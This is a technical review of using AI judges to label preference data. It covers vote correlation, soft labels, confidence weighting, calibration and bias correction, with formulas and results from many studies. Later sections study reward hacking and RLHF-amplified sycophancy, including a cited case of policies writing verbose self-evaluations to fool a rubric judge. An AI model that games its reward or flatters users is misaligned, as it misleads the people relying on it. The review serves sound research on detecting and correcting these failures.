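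Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the two probabilities keeps position bias from favoring either response, but it also pulls the result toward 50%. Suppose the quality gap is 2 in log-odds and appearing first adds 2 to a response's log-odds. The judge gives the better response a 98% chance when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 74%, while the quality gap alone would give 88%. Averaging the log-odds instead, 4 and 0, gives the correct gap of 2 if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

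### When votes are not independent

Repeated sampling gives a useful measure of confidence only if the judge's errors vary between attempts. In their July 2026 audit of judges, Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority vote. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

The audit measures how far errors coincide with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. To predict a jury's accuracy, the team assumed that each pair has its own chance q of receiving a correct vote:

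$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Here p is the accuracy of a single vote. When ρ is high, s is small and most values of q lie near 0 or 1, so on most pairs the judge is either almost always right or almost always wrong. On LLMBar, these predictions typically differed from the observed accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions based on independent votes.

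If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of five independent votes is right 84% of the time, but the majority of five votes correlated at ρ = 0.7 is right only 71% of the time. The correlation also makes unanimity misleading. Independent votes would be unanimous on 17% of pairs, and 99% of those verdicts would be right. With ρ = 0.7, the votes are unanimous on 74% of pairs, and only 76% of those verdicts are right. A developer who treated a 5–0 vote as near certainty would therefore give full weight to many wrong labels.

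Panels of different models also did worse than they would if their judges' errors were independent. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied panels of up to 17 judges. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority disagreed with the human label on 34% of pairs. They combined three warning signs into a risk score: an evenly divided panel, judges whose confidence is not supported by the other judges' answers, and probabilities that change with the order of the responses or the wording of the grading criteria. In the half of the pairs with the lowest risk, the panel was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% when pairs were selected by how evenly the votes were split.

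The score flagged one unanimous but wrong verdict because the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the responses. This kind of checking takes many judgments. The LLMBar version used 30 per pair, from five judges under six conditions. It can also miss a bias that all the judges share and that doesn't depend on order or wording, so Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score does not guarantee a correct verdict.

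### Soft labels and weights

A soft label makes the judge's probability p the target for training. The loss is the same as cDPO's, except that each pair has its own probability:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = p\,L(m) + (1-p)\,L(-m)$$

A label of 0.55 sets a target of 0.20 for the implicit margin. If the margin is already larger, training on that label reduces it.

A weight instead multiplies the ordinary DPO loss by a number c, usually between 0 and 1:

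$$L_{\text{weighted}} = c\,L(m)$$

The loss still falls whenever the margin grows, so the target margin remains infinite and the weight only slows its growth. The table shows the push toward the labeled winner when p is 0.55 and c is 0.10.

| Current margin | DPO | Soft label, p = 0.55 | Weight, c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
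| 2 | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.01 |

Every pair starts a round at a margin of zero, where the two methods are identical. They diverge as training continues, especially over several passes through the data, when a policy can slowly memorize even a low-weight label.

Weights also matter only relative to one another. If nearly every pair in a late round has a weight of about 0.10, an optimizer such as Adam can cancel much of the reduction. Soft labels keep their targets in that case, but they depend more on the judge's exact probability. If an overconfident judge reports 0.90 for a pair that deserves 0.55, the target margin becomes 2.2 instead of 0.2.

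### Early uses of soft labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a reward model for harmlessness on soft labels from an AI judge. The judge answered a multiple-choice question about which response was less harmful, and its rescaled probabilities for the two options became the training targets. The researchers report that these labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

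They also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning usually committed the judge to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range, but only for labels produced with written reasoning. This limit removes differences in confidence among the confident verdicts by labeling them all 60%, just as cDPO does with an error rate of 40%. The paper describes these comparisons without giving figures.

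Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the two responses and trained a reward model on these soft labels, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with this reward model to those from the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the soft labels.

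The team also used token probabilities to make the judge's scores finer. The judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Two responses that would both have received an 8 could then get 8.1 and 8.4.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that soft labels can make DPO worse. A large model, PaLM 2-L, labeled pairs of plans for everyday activities, and a smaller one was the policy. In one dataset, the experimenters removed the pairs with a confidence of 0.8 or more, leaving mostly uncertain labels. DPO with hard labels then produced plans that beat PaLM 2-L's own 84.8% of the time, while the soft-label version won only 68.6%. The team's alternative won 86.9%:

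$$L_{\text{geometric}} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

At p = 0.55, this loss multiplies the margin by 0.1 before applying the sigmoid. The push is 0.05 at a margin of zero, as with the other two methods, but it is still 0.045 at a margin of 2. Like weighting, this reduces the influence of uncertain pairs without setting a finite target for the margin.

The researchers suggest that soft labels teach the policy to reproduce the judge's preferences accurately, including its uncertainty, while good writing depends on which response the policy makes most likely. Soft-label DPO did predict the judge's choices on new pairs best on average. But PaLM 2-L both labeled the training pairs and judged the final responses, so the evaluation favors a policy that moves further toward what the judge prefers, whether or not its plans are better.

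### Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, weight each pair by the confidence of a small model. If the model gives the chosen and rejected responses scores of s_w and s_l, the weight is

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w-s_l)-\tfrac12\big)$$

A score gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76. The weight multiplies the DPO loss, or another loss such as IPO or rDPO.

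The method, called CW-PO, first trains a model with 125 million or 500 million parameters to score responses, using the Bradley-Terry loss and human labels on 30% of the pairs. This model then labels the remaining 70%. Finally, a larger policy trains on those labels with the weighted loss. In these experiments, it makes five passes through the data.

Success is measured by how often a separate reward model scores the trained policy's response above the same policy's response before preference training. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on each of the two parts of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, and on both together.

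| Training labels | Harmless | Helpful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on all pairs | 65.7% | 58.5% | 72.7% |
| Small model's labels, most confident 30% only | 70.6% | 58.7% | 71.3% |
| Small model's labels, weighted by σ(s_w − s_l) | 70.3% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Small model's labels, weighted by C | 72.0% | 70.8% | 75.2% |

The last two rows test weighting most directly because they use the same labels. The weight σ(s_w − s_l) never falls below one half, so a near-tie keeps at least half the influence of a clear pair. Weighting by C gives a near-tie almost no influence, and the results improve by 1.7 to 5.1 points. It also gave better results than keeping only the most confident pairs, but each figure comes from a single run.

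The advantage over human labels is less certain. The small model's labels matched human labels on only 63 to 65% of the pairs, so its success could mean that the human labels were noisy or that the reward model used for testing tends to favor the same responses. The policies also had different starting points, because each first underwent supervised fine-tuning on the responses its own labels favored. Each win rate compares a policy with its own fine-tuned starting point.

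Afzali and colleagues also report an average gain of 5.2% over an earlier method that weights all of a small model's labels equally. But that method trains the small model differently, and its labels agreed with people on only 53 to 57% of these pairs, so some of the gain comes from better labels.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found less support for weighting. It tested more than ten external signs of reliability, including annotators' English proficiency and agreement between judges, on six preference datasets. Weighting comparisons by the best of these signs made practically no difference to how well a statistical model predicted preferences on four datasets, and made its predictions worse on the other two. The tests did not measure how well a trained policy wrote.

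### Labels read from the judge's activations

A judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the responses, can predict the human choice even when its verdict is wrong. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) used these activations to train probes, small classifiers that learn from human labels and leave the judge unchanged. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is deliberately the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people an average of 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the responses. Probes on the same judges reached 84.6%.

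Much of this came from length, since always choosing the shorter response gets 79.9% of these pairs right and a probe can learn that rule. After the team removed the influence of length and other surface features from the activations, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained some information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the right answer, the probes reached 54.8% and the order-averaged verdicts 54.5%.

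The team then trained policies with DPO on labels from a judge's verdicts, a simpler probe with 41 parameters, or people. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on LLMBar, verdict labels gave 46.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, probe labels 78.7% and human labels 82.5%. On RewardBench 2, where the judge's verdicts were already better, the figures were 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0%, respectively.

The large gain on LLMBar may also come mostly from response length, since 78.7% is slightly below what the shorter-response rule achieves on the full benchmark. The LLMBar test set had only 80 pairs, and accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't measure whether the policy writes better responses.

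*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) includes a small human evaluation of policies trained on probe labels. With IPO, the probe-labeled policy beat one trained on the original 50,000 labels. With DPO, it did worse than one trained on the original labels but clearly better than one trained on random labels. IPO's bounded target may have limited the damage from the probe's mistakes, which could explain the difference.

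### When the judge is confident and biased

A judge can be confident because one response is better or because it has a feature the judge favors, and confidence alone does not distinguish the two. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked verdicts on the adversarial LLMBar pairs by the judge's own confidence and measured accuracy among the most confident ones at every possible cutoff. The average was 43.1%, lower than the accuracy of all the verdicts together, so weighting these pairs by confidence would have favored wrong labels. LLMBar is an extreme case. On MT-Bench, the same calculation gave 78.0%, compared with 69.7% for all order-averaged verdicts.

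Like filtering, weighting can favor correct labels while strengthening a bias. In the late-training batch from the earlier filtering calculation, the judge's random errors are three times as widely spread as the true quality gaps. If the judge is unbiased, weighting each pair by the CW-PO formula raises the share of the total weight on correct labels from 60% to 65%. If the judge also adds 1 to the lead of responses with some irrelevant feature, weighting raises that share from 56% to 60%, but it raises the share on labels that favor the feature from 83% to 91%.

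Soft labels do not solve this either. Even without random error, the biased judge described earlier would give the better response in a near-tie a label of 0.77 if that response had the feature and 0.31 if it did not. The policy would learn that bias accurately.

### Calibration with human labels

A judge is calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The simplest way to correct an overconfident judge is to divide its log-odds by a constant chosen to match a small set of human labels. But this correction treats two equally confident verdicts alike, even if quality produced the confidence in one and length produced it in the other. In the example above, a judge that picks the response with the higher probability always chooses the one with the feature, so it is right half the time. If all the pairs were like this,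 calibration would move the judge's probabilities close to 50%, and the policy would stop learning the bias but learn nothing about quality.

To separate the two, a developer can predict the human choices from both the judge's log-odds and the suspected feature. If one response in each pair has the feature, the standard error of the estimated bias is at best about 0.12 with 300 human labels and about 0.26 with 60. Either number of labels is enough to detect a bias of 1, but with 60 the standard error is larger than a near-tie's gap of 0.2. This method corrects only the features that the developer includes, and it cannot remove a bias that people share with the judge.

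*DIAL* (2026) tests human-label budgets of this size. It combines 300 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 80 from MT-Bench or 60 from PandaLM with verdicts from up to 21 AI judges. Anchoring the predictions to the judges' consensus worked well when there were many AI verdicts, but when there were only a few, from five judges, letting the human comparisons change the consensus worked better.

Human labels can also set a confidence threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that gives no verdict when its uncertainty exceeds a cutoff. Human-labeled examples are used to set the cutoff so that, with high probability, the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a chosen limit. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) notes that such methods typically assume the human-labeled examples come from the same distribution as the pairs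 being judged.

Iterative training violates that assumption because each round's responses come from a new policy, so a threshold from the previous round may let through more errors than intended. Probes have a similar weakness. Applying a probe fitted on LLMBar to RewardBench 2 lowered accuracy by 29 points. A developer may therefore need new human labels in every round, and late in training many of those labels would be for near-ties, on which people often disagree too.

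## How a judge's bias becomes part of the reward

When a judge consistently favors some feature, that preference becomes part of the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a term for biases such as verbosity and flattery, and random noise. On this view, reward hacking happens when training raises the bias term instead of the true reward. Late in training, the differences in true reward between responses shrink, while the bias term stays the same size.

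### A constant bias and a shrinking spread of quality

Take the earlier judge, whose log-odds are the quality gap plus b for the response with some surface feature. A Bradley-Terry reward that fits this judge's labels well is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,h(y)$$

where q is quality and h(y) is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's weight is b whether the quality gaps are wide or narrow, so near-ties do not enlarge the bias itself. They enlarge its share of the differences in reward. If half the responses have the feature and it is unrelated to quality, its share of the reward's variance is

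$$\frac{b^2/4}{s^2 + b^2/4}$$

where s is the standard deviation of quality among responses to one prompt. The table uses b = 1. Its last two columns show the effect of one round of ideal training at β = 1, assuming that quality follows a bell curve.

| Spread of quality, s | Feature's share of reward variance | Gain in average quality | Responses with the feature, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
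| 2 | 6% | 4.00 | 50%, 73% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 50%, 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 50%, 73% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 0.04 | 50%, 73% |

The feature spreads equally fast in every row, but the gain in quality falls a hundredfold. Real improvement accounts for about 95% of the rise in reward in the top row and only 15% in the bottom row. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, 88% of responses have the feature after two rounds and 95% after three. A feature that is either present or absent can then spread little further, but responses can keep getting longer.

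GRPO's group normalization makes training favor the feature more strongly. The feature adds 0.49 units of advantage in the top row and 1.86 in the bottom row.

Data from real judges give a rough estimate of b. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human labelers called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. If those ties were exact, b would be about 0.8 overall, ranging from 0.1 in Yoruba to 1.3 in Spanish. These values could be too high, because some of the longer responses may have had small advantages that the labelers noticed but didn't think were enough to prefer them.

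In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of logistic regression to estimate the weights of several features at once. They fitted it to the verdicts of researchers and of four AI judges on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The difference between a judge's weight and the researchers' weight estimates the judge's bias relative to people. When a response's sources were one standard deviation more varied, researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to prefer it, and the AI judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers, while the researchers showed no significant preference on length. Adding an instruction against length bias to the prompt left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged, so developers can't rely on such an instruction to remove the bias.

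### When training increases agreement with the user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias in the labels changes what the policy does. By sycophancy they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the change in the rate of agreement is

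$$P_{\pi^*}(g=1) - P_{\text{ref}}(g=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing responses are overrepresented among the reference model's high-reward responses. When β is large, so that training moves the policy only a little, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

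where p is the reference model's rate of agreement and the bars denote average rewards. The direction then depends only on which kind of response has the higher average reward. If the reference model almost never agrees with the error, p(1 − p) is close to zero and even a badly biased reward changes little.

Under stronger optimization, a few responses with extreme rewards can reverse which behavior training makes more common. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 5. Corrections average only 0.5, and training at β = 5 makes agreement more common. At β = 1, where optimization is stronger, the few corrections with a reward of 5 dominate and agreement becomes less common. Best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, follows a similar rule, but the covariance uses the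 response's reward percentile raised to the power N − 1 instead of e^(r/β).

To connect the reward to the labels, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the error. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}{P(y_{\text{correct}} \succ y_{\text{agree}})}\right]$$

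If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, B equals the difference in average reward. If they do not, a positive B guarantees a tilt toward agreement only when B is large compared with the model's error on mixed pairs.

For the simple judge, B is b plus the average quality difference between responses that agree with the error and those that don't. This difference is usually negative. If b = 1 and agreeing lowers quality by 2, B is −1 and training reduces agreement despite the bias. If the judge measures a quality loss of only 0.2, perhaps because the error is minor or hard to spot, B is +0.8 and training increases agreement.

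A labeler can prefer the agreeing response in most pairs without making the reward favor agreement on average. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other 20% are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing responses win 56% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.10 lower than that of corrections, because the heavy losses outweigh the mild wins. Counting wins can therefore misidentify which kind of response the reward favors. The heavy losses come from clear pairs, so there are fewer of them to offset a judge's bias when few clear pairs remain.

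### Tests of the theory, and what carries over to AI judges

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it. The supporting responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the correcting responses did on the rest.

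They then split the prompts by the sign of this difference and sampled responses from a separate model for best-of-N selection. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user's error more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. The separate model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

These results support the claim that bias in the reward carries over to behavior. They do not test whether bias in the labels carries over to the reward, because the team never measured the bias in the labels behind the three models. The instructions may also have changed the style of the responses. If they made the tone more encouraging, a reward model that gives higher scores to that tone would appear to reward agreement.

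The theory applies unchanged to AI judges, because its formulas require only a reward or a set of preference probabilities, from any source. The 30 to 40% figure does not carry over to AI judges, because the team deliberately chose reward models trained on human comparisons. The suggested causes also concern human raters, who may choose a response because it is kind to the user or because they hold the same false belief. The second cause could also apply to an AI judge that shares the policy's misconceptions.

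Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight might avoid inheriting such biases from annotators. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that three AI judges favored the more sycophantic of two responses about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better.

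### Penalizing agreement

The most direct correction is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of each response that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the following penalty keeps agreement from rising while changing the resulting policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta\log\frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

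Each M is the average of e^(r/β) over responses of that kind from the reference model. If the two kinds have the same distribution of quality, λ equals b and the penalty removes exactly the judge's bias. If the bias is 1 and agreeing responses are uniformly worse by 0.2, λ is 0.8. That penalty keeps agreement at its starting level, whereas removing the full bias would let the quality difference reduce it. The penalty also does not reduce agreement that the policy learned in earlier rounds.

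Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with this penalty, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector for agreement, and the policy may learn to produce responses that the detector misses, such as those that endorse a belief only through selective framing.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes how to build such a detector from an AI judge. For every pair in a dataset, Claude Sonnet 5 classifies whether the prompt conveys an opinion and, if so, whether that opinion is true, false or unverifiable. The unverifiable category includes questions of taste, which a penalty on false beliefs does not cover. The judge then scores each response's agreement from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. It receives the responses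 in random order, without the dataset's label for which one was chosen.

### How reward models magnify small imbalances

Bharadwaj and colleagues also studied how biases involving length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness enter reward models. They used counterfactual pairs, in which two responses differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote a response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps side effects of rewriting from counting as an effect of the feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

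Four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data scored the list-formatted response higher in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, their rankings conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Conflict was least common for lists, which people also liked, and most common for vagueness and jargon, where it exceeded 50%.

The imbalances in the training labels were often small. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. When only one was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. But on the counterfactual pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can magnify slight patterns in the data. The comparison is inexact because responses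 in natural pairs also differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a reward trained on weakly biased labels can have a stronger bias.

Their correction adds counterfactual pairs to the training data. When neither response in an existing pair has the feature, GPT-4o adds it to the rejected response, and the chosen response stays chosen. No judge has to compare the new pair, and its label is as reliable as the original. Retraining on these pairs cut the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench.

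It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These reward models had not favored either feature more than people did, so the extra pairs pushed them too far the other way. This was likely because the feature appears only in the losing responses of those pairs, which teaches the reward model to penalize it. The constructed ties that Moya and colleagues used teach the reward model to give the feature no weight. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected rewards.

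A developer can also correct the judge before it labels anything. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes training a judge on preference pairs with misleading cues added and rewarding it for still picking the better response.

### Length control can overshoot

Length bias is hard to correct because longer answers are often better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that for each of six judges with a detailed rubric, the typical correlation between length and score among answers to the same question was 0.60 to 0.74. Answers that met more of the rubric's criteria were both longer and better, so this correlation alone does not establish a length bias. One family of writers averaged more than twice as many characters as another, yet their average scores were 0.868 and 0.875. These similar scores do not fully rule out a bias, since the longer answers could have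 been worse and gained from their length. But they show why a developer should not simply remove every correlation between length and reward.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that several recent reward models penalize length. They collected incorrect answers to grade-school math problems, along with concise and verbose correct answers averaging 171 and 477 words. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, picked it less often when it was verbose, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

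Their own correction works on the reward model's internal activations. The team averages the activations for verbose correct answers and for concise ones, and takes the difference as the direction for length. It then removes that direction from the activations h before the model computes a reward:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

where p is the direction, scaled to length 1. This reduced the length bias in both the older and the newer models without lowering their accuracy on concise answers. It also worked for position and for a bias against expressing uncertainty, which had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a hedge. Sycophancy and preferences for particular models' styles resisted it. Fein and colleagues suggest that these depend on context and are entangled with other features, so removing a single direction is not enough.

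### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A correction can make the policy worse even when it reduces the bias it targets. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They tested no penalty and two penalty strengths, with four runs of each. The table shows the two ends of the range.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
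|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU and response length would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which reward models already score poorly. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, so overconfidence may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

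Correcting a reward's bias toward length can make the policy shift further toward confidence. Suppose length and confidence both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the reward gives each a weight of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging adds words. Ideal training at β = 1 shifts each feature by its own weight plus −0.5 times the other's weight, so both rise by 0.5. If a correction sets the weight on length to zero, length instead falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1, twice as much as before, even though the reward's weight on confidence has not changed.

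The size of this side effect depends on how the features occur together in the policy's own responses, which a fixed test set doesn't show. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on fixed data can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the true reward of every response is known. In their proof, the same corrected reward leads to different outcomes with different reference models.

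They found the same problem in a published method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across AlpacaEval responses to all prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four newer reward models ended up favoring shorter responses. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On grade-school math, best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

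Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another. Twelve showed an improvement in the trained policy but did not track a stated set of other biases. The team recommends running best-of-N selection or a short training run with the corrected reward, using at least two different reference models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

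Sycophancy belongs on that list because it is also linked to length. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

### Putting the weights in view

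A rubric can make the weights explicit by scoring each behavior separately. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. A model scored its responses on each criterion and also ranked them under the constitution's guidance. The team then fitted a reward as a weighted sum of the scores.

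When Gemma 3 12B supplied the rankings, sycophancy received a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Ordinary preference labels would have hidden this difference. The researchers replaced the fitted sycophancy weight with a penalty and fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Afterwards, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the effect extended to arguments.

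The judge scored sycophancy by comparing the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. This comparison can help the judge tell sincere agreement from flattery, which is often not possible from a single response, but it requires more samples and more judging.

A rubric can also block a bias that nobody has identified, if no criterion represents it. Gaebler and colleagues changed some preference labels to favor job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models learned the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric could penalize treating men and women differently, but it had no criterion for which gender should benefit.

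This protection is less certain when the policy trains against the rubric for a long time. Gaebler and colleagues selected from fixed sets of responses, so their policies could not search for new ways to raise the score. Policies trained with reinforcement learning can, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models wrote verbose evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes such tricks less effective by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, and reports that omitting 30 to 50% of the criteria works best. Within a step, the judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. But if the judge has the same bias on every criterion, changing which criteria it uses does not remove the bias.

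## Experiments on whether noisy labels cause reward hacking

People who say that noisy labels cause reward hacking may mean different things. Random errors might only slow learning, which is not hacking. They might give some poor responses high rewards by accident, which optimization then finds. Or a systematic bias might give optimization a stable wrong target. These claims make different predictions:

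| Claim | Measured reward | True quality | If someone labels the same pairs again and retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error slows learning | Rises slowly | Rises slowly | Similar result |
| Random error creates false high rewards | Keeps rising | Rises, then stalls or falls | Different faults |
| Systematic bias sets a wrong target | Keeps rising | Stalls, or falls if the favored feature conflicts with quality | The same fault |

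If reward rises while quality falls in a single run, the problem is more than slow learning, but the cause could be accident or bias. To tell which, an experiment has to change only the labels.

### When random errors only slow learning

The simplest case is a program that checks answers and sometimes gets them wrong. If it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, whatever their content, the expected difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

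$$J = 1 - a - b$$

When both shares equal ε, J is the factor 1 − 2ε from the earlier sections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. The theory it describes predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when J is zero, and collapse when J is negative.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on long sums of decimals, using models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Moderate rates of random error delayed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. The survey also describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and 75.9% without reversals.

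One exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Slower learning also means a worse final model if training stops after a fixed number of steps, but a lower final score is evidence of hacking only if the measured reward has moved away from true quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly distinguishes harmful reward errors that cause hacking from those that only slow the rise in true reward.

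### Rarely sampled responses can look good by chance

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) gives the strongest theoretical argument that random error can cause reward hacking. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and the dataset covers the best one well but includes a bad one in only one comparison. If the best response's reward is 1 higher than the bad one's, a Bradley-Terry labeler still prefers the bad one 27% of the time. When that happens, DPO raises the bad response's probability relative to the best one's, and no other comparison corrects the mistake.

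They prove that in some such cases, the policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{e(1+e)} \approx 10\%$$

This equals the 37% chance that a rare response appears exactly once times the 27% chance that its label is wrong. The result applies to DPO, IPO and SimPO. Rashidinejad and Tian call this failure Type I reward hacking. In Type II, a good but rarely sampled response loses by chance, and training makes the policy less likely to write it, even if the starting policy was the best possible. Staying close to the reference model doesn't prevent either type, because closeness doesn't measure how much evidence the data contain for a response.

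The proofs show that these failures can happen but don't show how often they do. They also allow the data to come from models other than the one being trained. In iterative training, by contrast, the current policy writes the responses, so the responses it writes most often tend to get the most labels.

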